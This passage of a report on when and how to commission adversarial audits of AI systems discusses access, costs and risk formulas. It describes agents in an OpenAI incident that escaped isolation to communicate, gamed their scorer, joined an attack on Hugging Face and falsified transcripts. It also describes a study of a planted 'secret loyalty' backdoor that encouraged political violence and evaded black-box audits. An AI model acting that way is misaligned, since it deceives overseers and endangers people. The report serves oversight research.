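A covert test like GAO's is the best protection against a dishonest operator, but only if the auditors do not stand out. Officials who use the same accounts and credit cards for every inspection are easy to find, as Uber demonstrated. Auditors should change accounts and payment cards between tests and avoid working from the office. These steps do not stop a language model from recognising an unrealistic prompt, so auditors also have to write requests that a real customer might send.

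An announced test is still useful when the auditor needs thousands of answers or wants to see internal records. The auditor can accept a special interface, which makes this work faster, but should reserve part of the budget for testing the ordinary product through accounts the operator does not know about. For the lender, that could mean submitting 1,000 applications through the interface and repeating 75 of them through the public website. If the operator refuses to allow the website tests, the auditor can report how the interface behaves but not how the lender treats its customers.

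## A planted behaviour that outside tests missed, and what more access adds

An auditor who gets genuine answers from a system may still ask the wrong questions. There is usually no way to know how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the faults that audits missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and checking whether an audit finds it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a "secret loyalty" into three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a freely available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. A model with a secret loyalty covertly favours one person or group, in this case a particular politician. If a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic to help this politician, the model would encourage it, even if that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise it would behave like a normal assistant.

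The training data contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extremist who supported the chosen politician. In others, it refused to help an extremist who supported somebody else, or a supporter of the chosen politician whose own plans were not extreme. These counterexamples kept the behaviour narrow. In new conversations, the three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when the user was both extreme and a supporter of the chosen politician. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% for other politicians. A 7-billion-weight model trained without counterexamples showed it about a fifth of the time when either condition was missing.

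The researchers also trained three models with 7 billion weights each on data in which the planted conversations made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the total. These models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations.

### How the researchers audited the models

The researchers then tested all seven models with black-box methods. Five were fixed techniques:

- **Direct questions:** the auditor asks the model whom it is loyal to, when and how.
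- **A started answer:** the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model completes it.
- **Started private notes:** the auditor does the same with text that looks like the model's hidden planning.
- **No chat format:** the auditor removes the usual question-and-answer structure and has the model continue a sentence about its own loyalty.
- **Both sides of the conversation:** the auditor writes an opening message, and the model then writes the user's messages as well as its own.

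Each technique used ten prompts three times, so it produced 30 answers per model. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model while playing the user. They ran all these tests at five levels of prior knowledge:

| What the auditor knows | Fixed techniques: answers that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Never triggered the loyalty |
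| Level 2: models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Never triggered the loyalty |
| Level 3: as level 2, plus what triggers this loyalty | 0% | Never triggered the loyalty |
| Level 4: as level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Level 5: everything | 18% for the main 7-billion-weight model | Triggered it in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models |

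At the first three levels, each model gave 450 answers to the fixed techniques without revealing anything. An auditor who applied the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.7%. That figure would be correct for prompts like these, but the same models misbehaved in most conversations with the right kind of user.

The zeros at level 3 are not very surprising, because the loyalty appeared only with both an extremist and the right politician, and the auditor did not know which politician to mention. The fixed techniques also mostly asked the model to disclose the behaviour. A model that has learned a behaviour from examples may be unable to describe it, so a failure to disclose it is weak evidence that it is absent.

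### What changed when the auditor knew more

Once the auditor knew the politician's name, about 5% of the three main models' answers to the fixed techniques revealed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger describe detection as still low, but an auditor needs only one genuine confession, and each of these models gave at least five in 150 answers.

Genuine confessions are hard to recognise because models often invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions. An AI judge marked the suspicious answers, and when the researchers checked these by hand, about a third were false alarms. The researchers could tell because they knew what they had planted. A real auditor, without that knowledge, would have to follow up every plausible confession, for example by acting out the situation it describes.

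Petri's results were unreliable even at level 5, where it had full details of the planted loyalty. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of Petri's conversations, compared with 40% for the trained one. Petri also failed to trigger the loyalty in two of the three models trained on diluted data. The behaviour was so narrow that Petri's conversations often did not resemble the training examples closely enough to trigger it.

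An auditor could work through a list of suspects instead. With 100 politicians, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 100,000 conversations. An auditor who knew the trigger would need only 2,000, which may be practical. The level 3 result is therefore partly due to how few conversations the researchers ran. But in a search that long, a few innocent politicians would stand out by chance, so the auditor would have to test the leading suspects again.

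A quick look at the training data was more productive. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, without mentioning loyalties or politicians. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted ones. When about 3% was planted, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These numbers are very small, and a careful attacker could write training data that looks harmless. But an auditor who finds a single planted conversation learns which politician and what kind of user to test, which is roughly what the level 5 auditor knew.

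### How far a planted fault resembles a natural one

The planted loyalty was unusually hard to find because the researchers had trained the models to show it only in rare circumstances. Nobody had trained Amsterdam's Smart Check this way, and its biases affected ordinary applicants, so a large enough sample could reveal them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that black-box tests miss most faults.

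The experiment is a better guide to deliberate sabotage and to natural faults with a narrow trigger, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice only to people who mention two particular medicines. It may underestimate the danger of sabotage, since Lamerton and Roger expect an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test white-box methods. They suggest probes might succeed, because earlier researchers had used simple probes to detect other planted behaviours.

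### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study how the model reaches an answer, or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Training data, code and the developer's own test results show the auditor where to look. Casper and colleagues accept that companies have secrets to protect, but think secure facilities, restricted remote access and contracts can deal with most of the risk.

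Defenders of outside testing reply that an auditor who needs a company's permission may avoid offending it, while one who uses the public product can choose the questions and publish the answers. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators who work inside companies with extensive access and a much larger group of outsiders with less access but more independence.

Both sides have a point, because they address different weaknesses. Independence makes an auditor more likely to report a fault, but it does not help find one that the auditor's questions never trigger. The access an auditor needs also depends on the conclusion they want to support. GAO needed only black-box access to prove that four chatbots could help plan an attack, but that access is not enough to support a claim that a chatbot has no hidden loyalty.

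### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran their experiments on small classifiers as part of a wider attempt to measure how much access is worth compared with an auditor's other resources. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was, using its size as a stand-in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that produced equally good audits, which would mean that an auditor could trade one resource for another.

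The probes had to measure fairness gaps, catch answers that a developer had swapped, and detect whether a language model was lying. For the last two, the score is the chance that the probe picks out the false answer when given one false and one honest answer, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 for the larger probes | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
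| Catch a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 50% to about 69% | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, if the probe could see internals | Rarely helped |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | First internal layer added 13 points, each further one at most 1 | Added 17 points without internals and 6 with them | Added at most 3.5 points |

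The fairness result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Access to the model's internals cannot make those outputs much more informative, but collecting more outputs makes the averages more precise. A swapped answer looks like a normal one, so the probe needs internal evidence to detect that it does not match the question.

In the lie detection task, more data could partly replace access. On average, the probe scored 90% with 3,000 example conversations and no view of the model's internals, and 92% with only 100 examples and one internal layer. Adding one layer therefore helped more than using 30 times as much data. Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception, because enough data made up for the missing layers. Requiring the same access for every model could therefore demand too much for some and too little for others.

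These figures are not a reliable guide to how much more access would help in a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features and learned from artificial data. The language models were real, but the probes learned from conversations in which the model's instructions had told it to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested probes with full access and the most data on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 99% to 67%. For one kind, in which a model chose a different answer because the user had harmful intentions, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More data often made these results worse, probably because the probes became too specialised. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the results on other kinds of lies matter more than the near-perfect scores.

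The fairness result is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because it follows from the definition of a gap. The results on deception show that access can help a great deal, but they don't show how much it would help with an unfamiliar model.

### Six days at OpenAI

In practice, auditors negotiate access with companies. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many had been working on impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders could not have tested it without OpenAI's agreement.

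OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research for a two-day visit. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They questioned how OpenAI had put together its data and later pointed out gaps in it, so the company invited them back twice and gave them more records. They ended up with over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

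The extra visits improved the result. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. Even if a company hands over all its logs, some may therefore be partly false.

The seven agreed questions included what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined the attack. They did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent another attack, so the investigation could not show whether those plans would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

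OpenAI had the right to redact the report and used it to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version. The researchers state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their main conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it is also the clearest evidence in this case that access can make an auditor less independent.

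### What METR found at Anthropic

METR got more time at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spending eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They also read a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August.

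*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

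The public wording was therefore an understatement rather than a plain falsehood, since 1.97 is less than two, but it didn't tell readers that Anthropic itself was unsure. The omission mattered because the figure was close to a limit that Anthropic used to judge risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

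METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot examine most of the reasons for this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

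The terms still gave METR an important protection by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review of another part of the same risk report, had weaker terms. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it did not do so or redact anything. If a company does block a review, the public may never learn that the review existed, whereas readers at least know that something is missing when the auditor can disclose a redaction.

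### When to pay for access instead of more tests

More outside testing is the better use of money when the fault should appear in ordinary answers and the main problem is imprecision. In the loan example, increasing the test from 100 to 500 applications per group narrowed the confidence interval from 28 percentage points to 12. Access to the lender's model would have done little to improve that estimate. Each further application helps less, though, and halving the interval again would take about 2,000 per group.

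Access is the better investment when the fault is rare and the auditor does not know what triggers it. If a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 typical conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Searching the training data or the operator's logs might turn up a clue much sooner. Access is also worth paying for when the auditor needs to know what caused a known fault. It is essential when the system is not public or the claim is about the company's internal work. For example, questioning Claude could not have revealed the difference between Anthropic's two reports.

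A sample of training data, a set of logs or an unredacted report may give the auditor enough access, and an operator may release these more readily than a model's weights. In the lie detection task, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer, so it makes sense to start with a small request and ask for more only if the results justify it.

An auditor cannot buy access if the operator refuses and no law requires the operator to grant it. If the operator is willing, the auditor should settle the terms before paying for staff time. The terms should at least let the auditor publish its conclusions, list what the operator excluded or removed, and state whether those omissions affect the conclusions. If the operator insists on a veto over publication, an auditor whose purpose is to inform the public should usually spend the money on outside tests instead.

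## How to decide whether to commission one

Whether a system needs an adversarial audit depends mainly on how likely a serious fault is, how much harm it would do, whether a test would find it and whether anyone would then fix it. This decision comes before the choice between access and more tests.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Harm at stake | Auditor's access | Reason to doubt the documents | What testing added | What it could not show |
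|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Injury or death | Homicide records, interviews, published research | Developers did most of the research, and the ministry withheld its data | Problems with the police questionnaire | How often scores are wrong |
| Smart Check | Needless investigations, debt | The model itself, plus totals from live cases | Training data came only from past investigations | Too many flags, and a bias that had changed direction | Why the bias changed |
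| TikTok advertising | Hidden advertising to minors | Public website | The yearly audit gave no conclusion on protecting minors | Unlabelled advertising that matched minors' interests | Whether TikTok obeys the ban on profiled paid advertising |
| Four chatbots | Terrorist attacks | Ordinary accounts | Experts already knew that users can bypass safeguards | Usable attack information in under 12 hours | How often the chatbots fail |
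| Uber in Portland | Evasion of safety rules | Inspections, plus records from Uber | Uber had shown officials a fake app | No sign that the evasion had continued | That Uber blocked no further rides |
| Planted loyalty | Encouragement of political violence | Black-box, plus a sample of training data | An attacker would not document it | Very little until the auditor knew the politician's name | That a model has no hidden loyalty |

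Most of the tests were better at showing that a problem existed than at showing how common it was. Amsterdam came closest to measuring a rate because it had a record of every live application, but the pilot was still too small to be conclusive about the gender gap.

The cases differ most in what happened after the audits. Amsterdam ended its pilot within months, while in Spain there is no good evidence that the audit caused the later changes to VioGén. An audit prevents harm only if it leads to changes, so anyone thinking of paying for one should ask early who could act on the result.

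Limited access can also make an audit's results easier to ignore. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that VioGén's algorithm has had no independent audit, although it cites Galdon Clavell, who led one from outside. The reporters presumably did not count that audit because it was done without the ministry's data.

Nobody should use these cases to estimate how often audits find faults. Journalists and researchers seldom write about an audit that found nothing.

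### The audit risk formula

Financial auditors have a simple way to estimate the chance that a fault gets past them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The European Commission's rules for platform audits use these three risks. Under *AS 1101* (2010), a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard for financial auditors of companies listed in the United States, the higher the first two risks are, the lower the auditor has to make the third.

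Suppose an auditor reviews 100 similar AI systems (all numbers here are illustrative). Without any checks, 80 of them would have a serious fault (inherent risk 0.8). The operators' own checks miss half of these, so 40 faulty systems remain (control risk 0.5). A documentation review misses 40% of those, which leaves 16. The audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%. If an independent test then catches 70% of the remaining faulty systems, the risk falls to 16% × 0.3 = 4.8%.

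PCAOB's *AS 2315* similarly splits detection risk into two layers, one for broad checks on the accounts and one for detailed tests. It also has the auditor work backwards, choosing an acceptable audit risk, say 5%, and then calculating how good the last test has to be. Here, 5% divided by 16% is about 0.31, so the test may miss at most 31% of the remaining faults. If the operators' checks missed only 10% of faults instead of half, the audit risk after the documentation review would already be 3.2%, and the extra test might be unnecessary.

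The 16% is the share of all 100 systems that are faulty and pass the review. Someone with a favourable review needs to know instead what share of the passing systems are faulty. If the review raises no false alarms, 60 sound systems and 16 faulty ones pass, so the chance that a passing system is faulty is 16/76, or 21%. If a system also passes the independent test, the chance falls to 4.8/64.8, or about 7%.

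### Why independence is doubtful

Multiplying the risks gives the right answer only if the auditor estimates each one given the ones before it. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *Research Summary 1*, give the example of two firms with identical controls, one in a riskier business. More errors reach the controls in the riskier firm, so the same controls are more likely to let a serious one through. A single cause can also raise both the risk of errors and the risk that controls miss them. For example, an operator in a hurry to launch may collect poor data and skip its own checks.

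Dusenbury and his colleagues found that financial auditors adjusted their later estimates to reflect earlier ones. That is reassuring, but those auditors had long experience with company accounts, and few people have comparable experience with AI systems. The PCAOB also warns that its formula leaves out factors that may affect the risks.

The main worry in an adversarial audit is that the documentation review and the test miss the same faults. The 4.8% figure assumes that the test catches 70% of the faults the review missed, but an auditor is more likely to know how well the test catches faults in general. If it catches 70% of all 40 faulty systems, it misses 12. The audit risk could then be as high as 12%, if all 12 are among the 16 that the review missed, or as low as zero, if the test catches all 16.

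A live test probably overlaps less with a documentation review than a second documentation review would, because it uses different evidence. But some faults are hard to find by any method. The planted loyalty would not have appeared in an honest developer's documents, and hundreds of test questions also failed to reveal it. An auditor should therefore give a range, here 0 to 12%, and treat 4.8% as a rough middle value.

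### An expected-value rule

The audit risk formula shows how likely a fault is to slip through, but not whether catching it is worth the money. For that, the commissioner can compare the loss an audit is likely to prevent with what it is likely to cost. An audit is worth commissioning if

p·d·r·L > C + (1 − p)·f·F

Suppose a regulator is considering an audit of an online lender. The values are again illustrative:

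| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system has a serious fault | Unknown |
| d | Chance that the audit finds the fault | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the lender then fixes it | 0.8 |
| L | Loss avoided if the lender fixes it | €2m |
| C | Cost of the audit | €40,000 |
| f | Chance that the audit reports a fault in a sound system | 0.05 |
| F | Cost of such a false alarm | €100,000 |

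The left side is the loss the audit can expect to prevent. The right side is the price of the audit plus the expected cost of a false alarm, such as the lender suspending a sound system while its staff look for a fault that isn't there. The regulator can find the break-even point by setting the two sides equal:

p × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2,000,000 = 40,000 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 100,000

800,000p = 45,000 − 5,000p

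p = 45,000/805,000 ≈ 5.6%

The audit is worth its cost if the regulator thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 5.6%. If the system has passed only the documentation review in the earlier example, the chance is 21%, so the regulator should commission the audit.

The break-even point moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
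| The audit costs €80,000 | 10.6% |
| The audit finds only 10% of faults | 27% |
| The lender fixes only 20% of the faults found | 22% |
| The loss is €200,000 | 53% |
| The loss is €20m | 0.6% |

The loss is usually the hardest input to estimate. A commissioner could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten, so estimating it carefully matters much more than negotiating the price of the audit.

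### Where the numbers could come from

To estimate p, the commissioner can start with the record of similar systems. Welfare algorithms have a poor one. The Pulitzer Center describes a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, and a Michigan system that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Such cases justify a higher estimate for a welfare system than for one that recommends films, but they too are a biased sample, because systems that work get little publicity.

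Sometimes p is close to 1 before anyone runs a test. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warned in December that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. The covert test a few months later was still useful because it showed how serious the failures were and how quickly investigators could produce them. In such a case, the decision depends mostly on r. If everyone already knows about a fault and nobody has fixed it, another audit may not help.

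The chance of detection, d, depends on the kind of fault. For a gap between two groups, the auditor can calculate d from the number of cases tested. In the loan example, a test with 500 applications per group has about a 72% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 percentage points, but only a 21% chance with 100 per group. There is no such formula for a fault with an unknown trigger, but the auditor could estimate d by planting a few faults in copies of the system, as Lamerton and Roger did, and counting how many a second team finds.

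The false alarm rate, f, is about 5% when the auditor makes a single comparison at the usual threshold. With 20 independent comparisons it is 64%, which would raise the break-even point in the example from 5.6% to 12%. Automated grading can add false alarms too. When Lamerton and Roger compared an AI judge's labels with their own on 50 conversations, they disagreed with the judge on five, all of which were false alarms.

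No statistical method can provide r. The best guides are the operator's record and whether a regulator or court could force the operator to act.

### What a clean result is worth

An audit that finds nothing can still be useful if it gives people good reason to worry less. How much less depends on d.

If 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, p is 10%. An audit with d = 0.5 misses 50 of the faulty systems. With a 5% false alarm rate, it passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 905 systems that get a clean result, 50 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 5.5%.

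If d is only 0.1, the audit misses 90 of the faulty systems, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 90/945, or 9.5%. The operator can announce that it passed an independent audit, but nobody has learned much about whether its system is faulty. In the first three levels of the planted loyalty experiment, the test questions detected no loyalty in any model, so a clean result on them was no reason to lower p.

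The expected-value rule leaves out the risk that the operator will use a weak audit to answer its critics. An auditor should therefore publish an estimate of d with every clean result, for example "this test had a 72% chance of detecting a gap of 8 points".

A positive result can also be wrong. Of the 95 faults the audit reports in the same 1,000 systems, 50 are real and 45 are false alarms, so a reported fault is real only about 53% of the time. A second test on new inputs is usually worth paying for before shutting a system down.

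### Deterrence

So far, the rule counts only the faults that an audit finds, but the prospect of an audit can also discourage operators from cheating.

Inspection theory is a branch of game theory about how often an inspector has to check people who may be breaking the rules. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a lender can save €100,000 by ignoring a fairness rule, an audit has a 50% chance of catching it, and the fine is €1m. If the regulator audits a share q of lenders at random, the expected fine is q × 0.5 × €1m. This exceeds the €100,000 saving when q is above 0.2, so auditing more than one lender in five makes cheating unprofitable. With 100 lenders and a price of €40,000 per audit, testing 21 of them would cost €840,000, or €8,400 for each of the 100 lenders that could be audited.

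A larger fine can replace some of the audits. If the regulator can afford to audit only one lender in 20, the fine has to be above €4m. The regulator also has to choose lenders at random, because lenders that know when they will be audited can behave well until the audit is over.

Meta's response to Taiwan shows that a company may make this calculation. Taiwanese regulators told Meta to verify all its advertisers' identities or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, according to Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. It had resisted the same step elsewhere, where it faced no such penalty.

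It is less clear how much verification reduced scams. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a website for reporting scams. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it, which is probably closer to the effect of verification alone. Some of the harm also moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often.

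Deterrence works by changing operators' choices, so it would have done little about Smart Check's bias, which the city was already trying to remove. The threat of an audit might persuade a careless operator to look for faults it would rather not know about. But most of the deterrent effect comes from a programme covering many operators. A charity that pays for one audit can expect little deterrence unless other operators think they may be next.

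### What audits cost in practice

The published accounts of the six cases give no price for the testing alone, so the €40,000 in the example should not be taken as a quote. The closest figures come from Amsterdam, but the €500,000 estimate for Smart Check covers the whole project, and the €35,000 paid to Deloitte was for its input before launch, not for a test on live cases.

Published durations are a better guide. Eticas spent seven months on VioGén, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes eight months of tests on Smart Check. The TikTok and GAO tests themselves took days or hours, but preparing a test, negotiating access and checking the findings take much longer.

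If a skilled auditor costs €800 a day, again an illustrative figure, €40,000 pays for 50 working days. At that rate, METR's work at Anthropic, with two and a half staff for eleven weeks, would cost about €110,000. The 60-person chatbot test described earlier would take 180 working days and cost €144,000, excluding recruitment.

### Who bears the loss and who pays

An operator and a regulator using the same rule will often reach different answers. Suppose rejected applicants bear €1.8m of the €2m loss, and the lender bears only €200,000 in complaints and legal costs. For the lender, the break-even chance of a fault is then 53% instead of 5.6%. A lender that thinks the chance is 20% would save money by skipping the audit, even though the audit would be well worth it for the lender and applicants combined.

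The law can change this by moving the loss onto the operator. Meta calculated internally that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, according to Reuters. In the same documents, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Without liability, Meta had little financial reason to spend that much, since the advertisements it considered high-risk brought in as much as $7 billion a year.

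Where the law does not shift the loss to the operator, somebody else has to pay for the audit or require the operator to do so. Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside for free, but a country cannot rely on such offers. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their audits but lets them choose the auditors. It would be better for operators to pay into a fund and for the regulator to choose the auditor. The money would then come from those who profit from the system, and the auditor would have no reason to please the operator.

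### The objection that rights have no price

Some people will object to basing the decision on estimated losses and savings. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check because it affected citizens' fundamental rights, and no estimate of savings would have answered that objection. Adding up losses could also favour audits of systems used by wealthy people, since their losses are larger in euros.

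This objection is right that the rule must not decide whether to stop unlawful discrimination. If an audit finds it, the operator has to stop it even if the repair costs more than the measured harm. The rule only helps decide where to look first when there is not enough money to look everywhere. Without any estimates, that choice is left to habit or to whoever complains loudest.

A commissioner can also use the rule without putting a price on harm. With p at 10% and the other illustrative values unchanged, the audit is worthwhile if the loss avoided is more than about €1.1m. The commissioner then only has to decide whether preventing the harm matters more than that sum. For a tool like VioGén, where lives are at stake, almost everyone would say it does. For missed loans the answer is less obvious, and people affected by the system should have a say in it.

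Some critics think a system should not exist at all, and an audit cannot settle that. Council members in Amsterdam also wondered what else the money could have bought. According to the Pulitzer Center, Elisabeth IJmker recalled that a colleague had suggested hiring more people for personal contact with residents. Politicians should deal with these questions before anyone spends €40,000 on measuring error rates.

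### A fixed rule for high-risk systems

The alternative to estimating is to require an adversarial audit of every system in a certain class. The checklist published by the EDPB applies a mild form of this rule by recommending such audits for high-risk systems. A fixed rule is predictable, and an operator cannot escape it by arguing that p is low. It also avoids a weakness of the expected-value rule, which can give almost any answer depending on the guess at L.

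Much then depends on who decides which systems belong in the class. The US Department of Veterans Affairs labels some AI tools "high-impact", which triggers requirements such as testing before launch. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, reported that the department applied the label to a tool that drafts clinical notes but not to two general chat tools, which its leaders compared to search engines. An operator that classifies its own systems can avoid the rule by describing them in modest terms.

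A narrow definition can have the same effect. Since 2015, Spanish law has required oversight, including auditing, of automated decisions by public bodies, but Eticas points out that it covers only systems that work without human involvement. VioGén falls outside it because a police officer can raise the score. Eticas wants compulsory independent audits for any publicly funded, highly automated system that greatly affects people's lives, which is a more sensible boundary.

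A fixed rule can also lead operators to buy cheap audits that find little, because it requires an audit whatever its quality. The rule should therefore set a minimum for d, such as a 70% chance of detecting a gap of a stated size. With a limited budget, it is probably best to require tests for systems that can deprive people of their safety, liberty or basic income, test a random selection of the others, and use the expected-value rule to decide how much to spend on each.

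### When to test and when to repeat

An early audit prevents more harm than a late one. Suppose the lender's fault costs applicants €1m a year and would otherwise come to light after two years. An audit that finishes after 18 months can prevent only €500,000 of the €2m loss, so the chance of a fault at which the audit breaks even rises to 22%.

If an audit comes too early, the system may have handled too few real cases for auditors to measure its impact, as happened with Smart Check. Auditors can submit invented applications from the first day, because this doesn't depend on how many customers the lender has. Where invented cases would be unlawful, the operator can record the model's scores without acting on them, as Amsterdam could have done.

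Repeating the same audit on an unchanged system is rarely worthwhile. In the example, a clean result lowers p from 10% to 5.5%, just under the break-even point. A second audit with the same questions would also tend to miss the same faults, so its d would be lower than 0.5.

If an update has a 5% chance of introducing a new serious fault, p goes back up to about 10%, and the earlier clean result loses nearly all its value. An auditor should therefore repeat the audit when the model, its training data, its threshold or the people it is used on change, and check yearly in case the operator does not announce a change. The repeat can be much cheaper because the auditor already has the test cases and the software, though some of the questions should still be new. If it costs €10,000, the break-even chance is about 1.9%.

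### Cheaper substitutes

If the rule does not justify a full audit, a smaller check may still be worth doing. One option is log sampling, in which an auditor picks past decisions at random and checks each one by hand. Financial auditors have done this for decades. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in a sample of 60 may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. With one error, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, and the auditor would be wise to check more items. With two or more errors, the risk would be unacceptably high.

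Two of the PCAOB's instructions are especially useful for AI systems. The sample should ideally come from the whole period, which would include decisions made before and after any update. An item the auditor cannot check should normally count as an error. Otherwise, an operator could improve its result by losing unfavorable records.

Reviewing 60 decisions at half an hour each takes 30 hours, less than a tenth of the 50 days in the main example. But a sample this small cannot show whether a system treats two groups differently, and it will usually miss a fault that affects one person in a thousand. Because the operator keeps the logs, the auditor should check a few entries against users' own records.

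Complaint data is cheaper still, because the complaints already exist. It is most useful when someone other than the operator collects it. According to Reuters, Singapore's police reported in 2024 that over 90% of social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. That figure partly reflects how many people use the two platforms, but it is a good reason to look at them first.

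A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. People often do not know that an algorithm was involved, and those who do may have nowhere to complain. VA OIG found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had no AI-specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-written clinical notes, so a low number of reports there could be very weak evidence that the notes are safe. An auditor should raise the estimate of p when complaints cluster, but should not lower it because there are few.
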